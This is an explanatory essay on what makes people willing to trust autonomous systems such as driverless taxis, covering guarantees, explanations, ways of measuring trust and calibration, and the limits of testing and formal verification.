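# How guarantees and explanations affect people's willingness to trust autonomous systems

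## What is the question, and where did it come from?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, care robots and software assistants that pay bills. Psychologists and engineers have studied trust in automatic machinery since at least the 1970s, mostly among pilots and plant operators who could watch the machine and take over. Autonomous systems make the problem harder because the person affected by a decision often learns of it only afterwards.

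In August 2017 the computer scientist Michael Winikoff published a short article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. He argued that autonomous systems need to work well and that people also need grounds for trusting them. Ideally, he wrote, researchers would find those grounds by asking people whether they would be willing to trust a system while varying three things: whether it comes with guarantees about its behaviour, whether it explains itself, and how critical its decisions are. He gave a car's avoidance of accidents as an example of a decision that has to be right. "These experiments have not yet been performed," he wrote, so he said his own list of prerequisites for trust amounted to educated guesses.

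Researchers have since carried out parts of this programme, though apparently never all of it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), a study of programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions, found no clear benefit from giving people explanations at all, a result that would have surprised Winikoff's 2017 readers.

The factors he wanted to vary in 2017 do not match the prerequisites he guessed at, which were explanations, recourse (a way for a person harmed by the system to get compensation) and attention to human values such as privacy. He mentions guarantees only in a passage on regulation, where he reports an argument that certification and trust require mathematical verification, such as a proof that a car will never accelerate when it has detected another car directly ahead. Criticality is a feature of the situation, not a prerequisite, and it probably changes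 how much the other factors matter. For example, a person may not mind an unexplained song recommendation but still want to know why a car swerved.

### The argument of the 2018 paper

A few months later, Winikoff (2018) posed an academic version of the question in *Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems*. He asked in what situations people will *appropriately* trust autonomous systems, meaning that they come to trust the systems that deserve it and no others. He proposed three conditions, each of which he considered necessary.

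For a commuter deciding whether to ride to work in a driverless taxi, recourse means that someone pays if the taxi injures her. The payment could come through the courts, although in the 2017 article Winikoff worried about individuals suing multinationals. It could also come through insurance modelled on New Zealand's national scheme, which covers both residents and visitors for personal injury. Winikoff called recourse necessary because no system is perfect, so people need some basis for trusting an imperfect one.

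Explanation matters most when the taxi does something odd but correct. If it leaves the motorway two exits early, a passenger can't tell whether it is avoiding a traffic jam or is lost. Winikoff's own example was software that assigns rescuers to places after a disaster, where an assignment can look senseless to one rescuer but be right for the whole operation.

The remaining condition is verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification itself is right. The paper considers criticality because how much assurance a system needs depends on what happens when it fails. Winikoff argued that ordinary testing cannot provide enough assurance for autonomous systems, because they can behave in too many ways for any feasible set of tests to cover. This is the reason for using formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model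 of the system has a stated property in every case the model covers.

The conditions support one another. A commuter who claims compensation has to show what went wrong, and a taxi that records why it acted supplies part of the evidence. Recourse covers the failures that verification did not rule out. Winikoff also considered it helpful, but not essential, to give the system an explicit model of human values. Such a model could yield explanations in terms people care about, and it would let engineers check that the system breaks a principle only when every alternative is worse. One of his examples is a drone that hits airport equipment only if it would otherwise hit people or a manned aircraft. The list of prerequisites was based on educated guesses, and it changed within months. The earlier list, in the 2017 article, had included values but not verification.

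People already ride in vehicles that nobody has formally verified, which seems to count against the claim that all three are necessary. Winikoff anticipated this objection and replied that people who entrust their lives to inadequately verified systems are trusting excessively. The reply is reasonable, but it turns the claim into one about what people *ought* to require, which no survey of what people are willing to do could refute. This normative claim is also open to doubt. If the commuter has seen the taxi firm's complete accident record, and it is far better than any human driver's, it is hard to see why her trust would be inappropriate merely because the taxi cannot explain why it left the motorway.

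Winikoff did not claim that the three conditions are sufficient. He asked for experiments in which people consider systems that meet all three, so that researchers could find the cases where people still refuse and work out what is missing. In the 2017 article's experiment, by contrast, the researcher adds and removes guarantees and explanations to see what each contributes.

The paper also excludes decisions that people may think no machine should make, such as prison sentences, and systems that learn and change over time, because a proof made at design time may no longer hold for them and they can pick up biases in use. A taxi whose neural network learned to recognise pedestrians before it went on sale, and has not changed since, would formally still be in scope. But the verification methods Winikoff had in mind suit programs whose goals and plans a programmer has written out, and a trained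 network has no written-out plans to inspect. He acknowledged that even for suitable programs, the methods could handle only small systems. In practice, the argument does not cover much of what people now mean by an autonomous system, including driverless cars that learned to drive from data and assistants built on large language models, which may also behave differently after each update.

Others have described the same difficulty from the engineering side. In a paper on the state of the art, David Harel of the Weizmann Institute and his co-author argue that the task is too complex for traditional model-based methods and that systems trained end to end are not trustworthy enough, so they recommend combining the two. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff (2024) pointed to a similar gap in research on explanation, most of which deals with a single component such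 as a learning algorithm. The commuter wants to know why the taxi turned off, and the answer may involve several components. An experimenter can still tell people that a taxi comes with a guarantee and record how they react, whether or not any manufacturer could honestly give that guarantee.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers now distinguish several things that Winikoff's question groups under the word "trust". The standard treatment, *Trust in automation* by the engineers Lee and See (2004), defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The commuter's goal is to arrive at work on time and unhurt. She is uncertain what the taxi will do, and she is vulnerable because she will suffer if it does the wrong thing. Someone watching the same taxi from an office window has an opinion of it, but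 that opinion isn't trust in this sense because the onlooker has nothing at stake.

Reliance is behaviour, such as getting into a driverless taxi. It often follows trust, but not always, so the number of rides people take is weak evidence of how much they trust the taxi. A commuter may trust it but take the bus because the fare is lower, or distrust it but ride anyway because the last train has gone. Lee and See note that operators who trust a machine may have no time to switch it on, and that operators with high confidence in their own skill tend to keep manual control.

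Willingness to trust, which Winikoff proposed to ask about, falls between the attitude of trust and the act of relying on a system. It means a person's readiness to rely on the system, whether she states it in advance or shows it by a choice. Some researchers call this readiness trust. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, compares the field's two most cited definitions, Lee and See's and a 1995 one by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman that defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. It connects them with a simple model in which a person weighs her attitude to the system against the risk she perceives to form an intention to rely on it or not.

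That model matters for criticality because a higher risk can change people's decisions without changing their trust. If the commuter is told that today's route runs along a cliff road with no barrier, she may decline the ride even though she trusts the taxi as much as before. Researchers who record only her refusal cannot tell whether the higher risk or a loss of trust caused it.

Trustworthiness is a property of the taxi, not the commuter. It is how well the taxi deserves to be relied on for a given task, and it might be high on dry city streets and low in heavy snow. Calibrated trust is trust that matches trustworthiness, so the commuter's trust should be high in June and low in a blizzard. If she rides through the blizzard because the taxi never failed her in summer, she overtrusts it. If she refuses it on a dry morning and drives herself, exhausted, when the taxi would have been safer,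 she undertrusts it, which Lee and See call "distrust". They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. A commuter whose trust barely changes between June and the blizzard has poor resolution, however much she trusts the taxi on average.

Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both done damage outside the laboratory, and Lee and See cite cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit of automation.

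"What makes people trust a system more?" and "What makes people trust it when they should?" need separate answers. Imagine that two taxi firms, one safe and one dangerous, both install a pleasant voice that explains each manoeuvre. If the voice raises trust in both firms equally, it has worked by the first standard. By the second, it has probably helped people who were too wary of the safe firm and harmed the dangerous firm's customers. An explanation improves calibration only if it helps customers tell the two firms apart. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Winikoff asks about willingness to trust in his 2017 article and about appropriate trust in his 2018 paper, so the experiment described in the article would not by itself answer the paper's question.

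### The evidence available in 2017

Winikoff drew on *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) for the importance of explanation. The study surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. The physicians rated 15 statements about what such a program should do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

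| The program should... | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |

Explanation ranked first of all 15. The statements on accuracy were about perfection, so the ranking doesn't show that doctors cared more about explanation than about accuracy. A doctor could think it silly to demand perfection and still insist that a program be right nearly all the time. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert, which is a high standard of accuracy, provided it also had the interactive abilities they wanted. The ratings for infallibility also varied much more, which the averages don't show. These programs only gave advice, so a doctor could read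 the explanation and then overrule the machine, which the commuter in the back seat cannot do.

The other main source, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), found that trust in robots was more strongly linked to performance, such as reliability and false alarms, than to attributes such as the robot's personality or resemblance to a human being. Hancock and colleagues pooled the studies they could find, ten with correlations and eleven with experimental comparisons. Trust correlated with performance at 0.34 and with attributes at 0.03. In the experiments, differences in performance shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for attributes.

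The ranking is plausible, but the evidence for it was thin. The experimental figure for performance rests on two studies. Human characteristics seemed to make almost no difference, but only two experiments had tested them, and Hancock and colleagues warned against drawing much from that result. Nearly all the studies measured trust with a single self-report after the session. A later update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, found that the person, the robot and the context all significantly influenced trust.

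Hancock and colleagues also leave a gap for Winikoff's purposes, because their search terms include failure rate and predictability but not explanation, verification or compensation. Most of what they call performance is something participants could observe, whereas a guarantee is a statement about behaviour the commuter has not yet seen. Another meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction*, recommends that research on building trust concentrate on robot performance in situations where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. This suggests that a guarantee might matter most in such situations. A first ride in a driverless taxi is one of them, and a guarantee is one of the few things a firm can offer before the ride begins.

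## How can willingness to trust be measured?

In 2017 Winikoff proposed asking people whether they would be willing to trust a system. This is the easiest method, but people may not know what they would do, and what they do may depend on much besides trust. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sorted researchers' methods into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. For a commuter deciding whether to take a driverless taxi, these are roughly what she says she thinks of it, what she does and how her body reacts.

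### Questionnaires and stated intentions

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. The most common is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Respondents rate statements such as "the system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven of the statements express trust and five express distrust. Researchers often replace "the system" with "the AI" and rarely check whether the altered scale still works.

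Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because the two sets of ratings correlated at about −0.95 in their data. Many later researchers therefore reverse the five distrust answers and average all twelve into a single score. Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this is valid. They showed 1,485 people in the United States a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, with one system behaving well and the other badly. In the videos of bad behavior, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

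The scale easily distinguished good systems from bad ones. Mean trust in the car was 4.10 when it drove safely and 2.06 when it did not, and the chatbot's figures were 4.57 and 2.00. But a single score fitted the answers badly. Trust and distrust correlated at only −0.70, and a model that treated them as two separate factors fitted much better, although it still missed one of the usual standards. Its RMSEA, an index of misfit that should be below 0.06, was 0.103, compared with 0.157 for the single-factor model.

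Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately. They acknowledge that people may answer negatively worded statements differently, which would produce two factors even if distrust were merely the absence of trust. Separate scores are still useful because a commuter who knows nothing about a taxi firm and one who has read about its crashes could get similar scores on a combined scale. A guarantee might be enough for the first commuter but do nothing for the second, and the combined score would not show why.

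The same experiment shows how hard it is to ask about risk. Participants rated how risky each scenario was from 0 to 100. The average rating was 39 for the safe car and 89 for the unsafe car, although a collision would have been equally bad in both videos. The ratings therefore reflected how well the car drove as well as what was at stake. To find out whether people noticed a difference in criticality, an experimenter should ask separately how bad a mistake would be and how likely one is.

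Like the onlooker at the office window, the participants were also unaffected if the car drove badly. This weakness is worse for stated intentions, such as answers to "Would you take this taxi tomorrow?" In a vignette study, people read or watch a described situation and say what they would think or do, so they can agree to board an imaginary taxi without taking any risk. Still, a stated intention is closer than an attitude scale to the willingness that Winikoff wanted to know about. Experimenters should keep questions about intentions separate from questions about attitudes. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* reports that many questionnaires mix them. A mixed score would hide the difference between trust and the decision to rely on a system in cases like the cliff road, where the risk changes only the decision.

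### Behaviour and bodily signals

Experimenters can measure willingness to trust by having people hand something over to a system, so that trusting it has consequences for them. One experiment with a robo-advisor, a program that manages investments, measured how much money people invested. People can also hand over work. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* lists studies in which people chose between manual and automatic control, or chose how much to automate. The amount invested is a finely graded measure and involves a real possibility of loss, but it reflects appetite for risk as well as trust. A cautious saver might also invest little with an excellent human adviser. Offering the same person a gamble with known odds would help separate her caution from her distrust of the program.

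Many laboratory studies of AI record whether people accept its advice. The simplest measure, the share of cases in which a person's answer matches the AI's, can badly overstate how much people rely on the AI. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI, which was wrong about four of the students, gave them advice. People agreed with the AI 73% of the time. However, about half of the participants had to give their own answer first, and they changed it only 35% of the time when the AI disagreed, so much of the agreement came from people who had already reached the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise states that reliance can't be inferred when a person's first answer matches the advice.

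Asking people to answer before they see the advice solves this problem but can change the behaviour under study. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who answered first accepted wrong advice more often than people who saw the advice immediately, although earlier work had suggested the opposite.

Advice is also an imperfect model of autonomy, since an adviser waits for approval and an autonomous system does not. With an autonomous system, the nearest equivalent to rejecting advice is intervening, for example by taking the wheel or pressing a stop button. Interventions are useful to measure because they happen at a definite moment, so the experimenter can see which manoeuvre prompted them. A lack of intervention is harder to interpret, because a passenger who does nothing may be content, asleep or frozen with fear, or may have few ways to intervene, as in a taxi without a steering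 wheel. People also take over for reasons other than distrust, such as enjoying driving.

Measuring how long a person looks away from the system partly fills this gap, because it gives a continuous record without asking any questions. People who trust a system tend to oversee it less, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, and Rosenthal and Carter measured how long supervisors looked away. But people also watch things because they are easy or interesting to look at. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) tested visual attention as an indicator of distrust and found that images that were easier to classify drew more attention than harder ones. Unless an experimenter keeps the difficulty of the scene constant, a difference in gaze may be unrelated to trust. People may also look away from a system they distrust because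 something else, such as a ringing phone, distracts them.

Researchers can try to measure trust through bodily signals, such as skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and electrical activity in the brain. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance goes with higher trust. Such signals might distinguish a commuter who rides in an autonomous taxi because she trusts it from one who rides because the last train has gone. However, low skin conductance reflects calm and low mental effort in general, so a commuter on her way to a job interview may sweat in a taxi she trusts. These measures also need special equipment, which makes them impractical for large samples.

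### How attitude and behaviour come apart

The choice of method matters because questionnaires and behavioural measures can give different results. Spillner and colleagues compared a trust questionnaire with behaviour and found a correlation of 0.25, both for agreeing with the AI and for switching to its answer. Stated trust therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between trust and reliance, and others in which they differed so much that one team wrote of a "trust reliance paradox". *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* lists workload, risk and the system's performance among the other influences on reliance.

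One problem is that most experiments ask people to rate their trust only once, after they have used a system many times. Luo, Du and Yang call this rating a "snapshot" in *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*. Suppose two commuters each rate a taxi firm 5 out of 7 after a month of rides. One began at 2 and gained confidence every week. The other began at 7, fell to 3 when the taxi braked late at a junction, and has partly recovered. They would probably react differently the next time a taxi brakes late. A single rating also depends on memory, because each commuter has to sum up a month of rides in one number.

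Luo and colleagues had people play ten rounds of a treasure-hunting game with a computer assistant. After every round, they asked "How much do you trust the intelligent assistant?" on a nine-point scale. Asking this often means each measurement has to be short, and one question covers much less than twelve. Repeated questions may also prompt people to think about trust when they otherwise wouldn't.

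*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) gives the clearest example of attitude and behaviour changing separately. Its 131 participants, 61 in a laboratory and 70 online, either sorted geometric shapes into two categories or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone first worked alone. In a second session, on another day, they judged 216 images with advice that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had generated with fixed error rates. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first third of the session, dropped to 75%, then 60%, then 45% in the middle third, and returned to 90% in the last third. The best performers won a bonus, which gave participants a reason to avoid mistakes. At five points, participants rated their trust and their distrust, each from 1 to 7.

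Trust fell and distrust rose once the advice had become bad, although the first drop in its quality, to 75%, made no clear difference. Neither rating recovered when the advice improved, but people's behaviour did. Their performance, on a scale where 0 means guessing, fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 or 1.4 while the advice was bad, then returned to 2.0. They also reported using the advice as much as they had at the start. A researcher who had only the final trust rating would have expected people to be neglecting the advice.

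The paper's results and discussion both describe a fall in trust after the advice got worse, and so does the doctoral thesis that includes the study, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2025). The paper's abstract states the reverse, that trust rose and distrust fell, but this appears to be a mistake.

Peters and Scharlau also told about half of the participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to use the advice. These participants accepted 77% of the advice, compared with 78% in the other group. People who reported more trust gained more from correct advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from incorrect advice (−0.39), so a trust score alone cannot show whether people trust when they should.

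### The mathematics of calibration

To find that out, an experimenter has to record what people do when the system is right and, separately, what they do when it is wrong. Let H be the share of the system's correct decisions that a person relies on, and F the share of its wrong decisions that she relies on. A perfectly discriminating person would have H = 1 and F = 0. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, turns H and F into two numbers:

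- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. Sensitivity is the person's ability to tell the system's right decisions from its wrong ones. It is zero if she relies on both equally often. Bias, c, is her general readiness to rely on the system. It is negative if she leans towards relying and positive if she leans towards refusing.

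In an invented example, passengers in a driverless taxi can let each manoeuvre go ahead or stop it. Half of them have been told that the taxi comes with a guarantee.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without a guarantee | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| With a guarantee | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.71 |

In the first row, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.40) is −0.25, and the difference, computed before rounding, is 0.78. The guarantee makes people rely on the taxi more, but their reliance on wrong manoeuvres rises more than their reliance on right ones, so they become slightly worse at telling the two apart. If a study measured only reliance, the guarantee would look like a success.

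Results can improve even when sensitivity falls. If 90% of the taxi's manoeuvres are right, the guarantee adds 13.5 correct decisions to rely per 100 manoeuvres (15% of 90) and 2.5 incorrect ones (25% of 10). Passengers benefit overall as long as letting a wrong manoeuvre go ahead is less than 5.4 times as bad as stopping a right one, which is probably true for a clumsy choice of lane but surely false for a collision. Because the same change in behaviour can be good or bad depending on how critical the decision is, researchers need to report H and F along with any summary of them.

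Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these formulas to ten datasets on people taking advice from AI, covering over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos. They counted only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to change their minds. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People can gain by more often following an AI that is more accurate than they are, even if they cannot tell when it is right.

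Restricting the count to disagreements matters because people's answers can match the AI's advice even when they don't rely on it. If there are only two possible answers, someone who ignores the AI and classifies 80% of images correctly will match 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. That gives a d′ of 1.68, a high score even though she never used the advice. In Peters and Scharlau's data, people's answers matched 86% of the right advice and 45% of the wrong advice, which gives a c of −0.47 and suggests a strong leaning towards the AI. Among images where the advice contradicted the person's answer from the first session, the figures were 74% and 35%, which gives a c of only −0.13. Even these figures are imperfect, because some people would have changed their answers on a second viewing without any advice.

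The same method works when people judge whole systems instead of single manoeuvres, as when a commuter chooses a taxi firm. H is the share of people who accept a ride from a safe firm, and F is the share who accept one from a dangerous firm. If both firms advertise a guarantee and both shares rise by a similar amount, the guarantee, like the pleasant voice, has failed to help people tell the safe firm from the dangerous one.

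These measures require the system to be wrong sometimes. If it never errs, there are no wrong decisions to rely on, so F is zero divided by zero and d′ cannot be calculated. If it errs only a few times, the estimate of each person's F is very rough. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, for example, four of the 15 answers were wrong, so each person's F could take only five values. A study with a flawless system can detect undertrust but not overtrust, because every refusal is a mistake and every act of reliance is correct. Anything that makes people rely more, even a worthless guarantee, will therefore seem to improve their judgement.

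## What does a guarantee promise, and do people understand it?

A guarantee is an assurance that a stated property of a system's behaviour always holds under stated assumptions. Winikoff turned to formal verification (mathematical proof) because he thought testing could not provide enough assurance. But proofs also have gaps, which passengers may not notice.

### What testing can establish

Suppose engineers drive a taxi towards a parked car n times and it stops every time. It may still have a fault that has not shown up yet. If it fails on each approach with probability p, and the approaches are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. At the borderline,

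(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 successful approaches, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the taxi fails less than once in 100 approaches. They need about 30,000 approaches without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 10,000.

Because fatal crashes are rare, the same calculation produces very long distances. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for making driverless cars verifiably safe, cites 275 million miles as the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that such cars kill no more often than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) aims for half the human rate and doubles the result as a safety margin, so it requires 844 million miles without a failure.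 Strictly speaking, the mile count starts again whenever engineers change the software.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Thirty thousand approaches in sunshine are weak evidence about how the taxi will behave in snow. But testing has the advantage of covering the whole taxi, including its sensors and brakes, even if nobody understands how those parts might fail.

### How a proof works

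Formal verification starts from a precise description of the system. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes two main approaches. Engineers can prove the property they want from a logical description of the system, or they can use model checking, in which a program checks the property against everything a model of the system could do.

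A taxi's decision-making program might have three yes-or-no beliefs: whether a car is ahead, whether the light is red and whether the passenger has asked to stop. A "belief" here is an entry in the program's memory that is set by the sensors and may be wrong. Three beliefs allow eight combinations. The engineers specify what the program does in each and how one situation can lead to another. They then write the property they want to check in a temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always" and "eventually", and the model checker follows every possible path. If a path breaks the property, the checker prints it as a counterexample, which helps the engineers find the fault. If no path does, the property holds in every case the model covers, so running the model again would provide no further evidence.

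Each extra yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations, so thirty beliefs allow more than a billion. This is one reason the methods Winikoff had in mind could handle only small systems.

A proof about a model is useful only if the real taxi behaves like the model. Some tools narrow this gap by checking the program itself. Java Pathfinder, for example, explores every path through a Java program, although it is much slower than ordinary model checking. But checking the program doesn't cover the weather or other drivers. Dennis and colleagues warn that when engineers model the outside world too, they make assumptions that users, and even the engineers themselves, may not notice. They therefore recommend proving only that the program never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, whatever information it receives.

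### The car that "knows"

Winikoff's example in The Conversation has this modest form, because the car must not accelerate "when it knows another car is directly ahead". Engineers could write it as

always(believes-ahead → not accelerate),

where the arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". A passenger may well hear a different promise:

always(ahead → not accelerate).

The first formula is about the taxi's decisions and the second is about the road. They come apart whenever the taxi's belief is wrong.

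| Is a car ahead? | Does the taxi believe so? | Does it accelerate? | Guarantee about beliefs | Guarantee about the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No | Holds | Holds |
| Yes | No | Yes | Holds | Broken |
| No | Yes | Yes | Broken | Holds |

As an illustration, if the sensors miss 1 car in 10,000, a fleet that encounters a million cars will miss 100 of them. The taxis could accelerate in all 100 cases and the guarantee about beliefs would still hold, as it would for a taxi with its sensors unplugged.

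In ordinary English, people can only "know" things that are true, so a taxi that wrongly registers a car ahead does not know that one is there. A guarantee about what the taxi knows would therefore allow it to accelerate, while a guarantee about what it believes would not. Engineers can prove a guarantee about beliefs by examining the program alone, whereas what the taxi knows also depends on what is on the road.

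To derive the formula about the road from the one about beliefs, the engineers also need the premise always(ahead → believes-ahead), which means that the sensors never miss a car. No real sensor is that good, and engineers can only find out how often one misses by testing it. They would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the sensors miss fewer than 1 car in 10,000.

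The proof is still worth having because it rules out crashes caused by bad decisions based on good information. Dennis and colleagues point out that the decision-making program often replaces a human operator, so it makes sense to ask whether it would decide as the human would, given the same information. Proofs can also reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that careful verification gives engineers some confidence that a component has no faults, and that failure-free operation then strengthens that confidence. In an example in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), engineers who can justify some confidence in advance need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. That confidence is difficult to justify because even a long record of successful verification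 can't distinguish systems with no faults from systems whose faults very rarely cause a failure.

Even the guarantee about the road would leave a lot out. A taxi can hit the car in front without accelerating, just by keeping a steady speed. On a busy motorway there is nearly always a car ahead, so a taxi that followed the guarantee literally could hardly ever speed up. The engineers have to specify a distance, as Dennis and colleagues did for a cruise-control system that accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

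Choosing the right property to prove is a matter of judgement, which the proof itself doesn't check. *claimcheck* (2026) presents a tool for catching formal specifications that don't match what their writers meant. One language model translates the specification back into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. When the second model also saw the formal specification, its score fell by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

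### Can people tell what a specification allows?

Researchers often recommend formal specifications as a way for people to check what an autonomous system will do. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, but none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors. The team, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, therefore ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

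Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag played on a grid. Each case showed the starting position and a set of rules for the blue team's robots, which had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. MIT News (2023) summed up the task as "If the robot follows these rules exactly, does it always win?" Participants could answer that following the rules always led to a win, that no plan could satisfy the rules, or that some plan could follow the rules and still lose. The rules appeared as a logical formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorers received another $25.

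On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so a person who answered "always wins" every time would have scored higher, at about 50%. Participants liked the English text best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

Participants tended to say that the rules guaranteed a win, so they were usually right when this was true and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although the question was about every plan. A passenger who made the same mistake would accept a guarantee that still allowed a crash.

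Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better (familiarity and score had a correlation of 0.28), but they were also very confident, even when they were wrong. Experts rarely check specifications by hand, so the task was unfamiliar to them too. On the other hand, the rules were at most a paragraph long, and a real taxi's rules would be far longer.

Practice may not help much. In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. Accuracy was 65%, and people who had active learning, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than people who had no active learning.

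Some of the difficulty comes from the logic itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a robotics talk whose introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked students who had taken a course on the subject, and 29 researchers who had used the logic, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The researchers got 15% of the translations into English wrong, and the students got 23% or 24% wrong, depending on the year. Writing formulas was harder, and the researchers got 28% wrong and the students 47%. The most common mistake was to leave out "always". Without that word, Winikoff's formula would apply only to the first moment of the taxi's journey.

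Automotive engineers have similar trouble. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 of them at Bosch, all with some experience of formal methods. Of these, 44% found formal notation hard to understand and 34% found it easy. Yet 29 of the 41 thought that formal verification would definitely or very probably make systems safer. Engineers can reasonably value a method whose notation they find hard, but their approval is not evidence that they understand a particular result.

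Kaleeswaran and colleagues also tested whether a clearer presentation would help. Thirteen engineers first studied a model checker's raw output about a fault in an airbag system. They then studied a fault in a power steering system, with an explanation that named the conflicting requirements in nearly ordinary English and highlighted the step where things went wrong. Six of the 13 found the raw output easy to understand, while 12 found the explained version easy. Four correctly identified all the conflicting requirements from the raw output, and nine did so with the explanation.

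The experiment had no control group, and everyone saw the explained version second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But the second system was harder, which should have made the explanation look less useful. A more important limitation for passengers is that the engineers were reading counterexamples, which show why a proof failed, so the experiment did not test whether they understood what a successful proof covers.

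### What lay people make of a mathematical guarantee

A taxi passenger would probably never see a formula. She would see a sentence or two in an app, so studies in which ordinary people read plain accounts of a guarantee are more relevant to her. Many of these studies concern differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for people whose data goes into published statistics. The publisher adds random noise so that no one person's data can change the chance of any result by much:

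P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data).

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, her taking part can make a result at most about 11% more likely, but if ε is 3, it can make a result up to about 20 times as likely. So two companies could both truthfully advertise differential privacy and give very different protection.

People find this hard to grasp from words alone. *We Need a Standard* (2025) cites one study that found written descriptions ineffective and another that found numerical explanations could improve understanding, though people with weak number skills often struggled. Pictures seem to work better. In *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models*, Xiong, Wu and Wang (2022) designed illustrations of how the noise protects people and tested them in two online experiments with 595 participants. Participants who understood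 the idea well enough wanted strong protection when companies would use their data commercially. People need some understanding of a guarantee before their choices can reflect how much protection they want.

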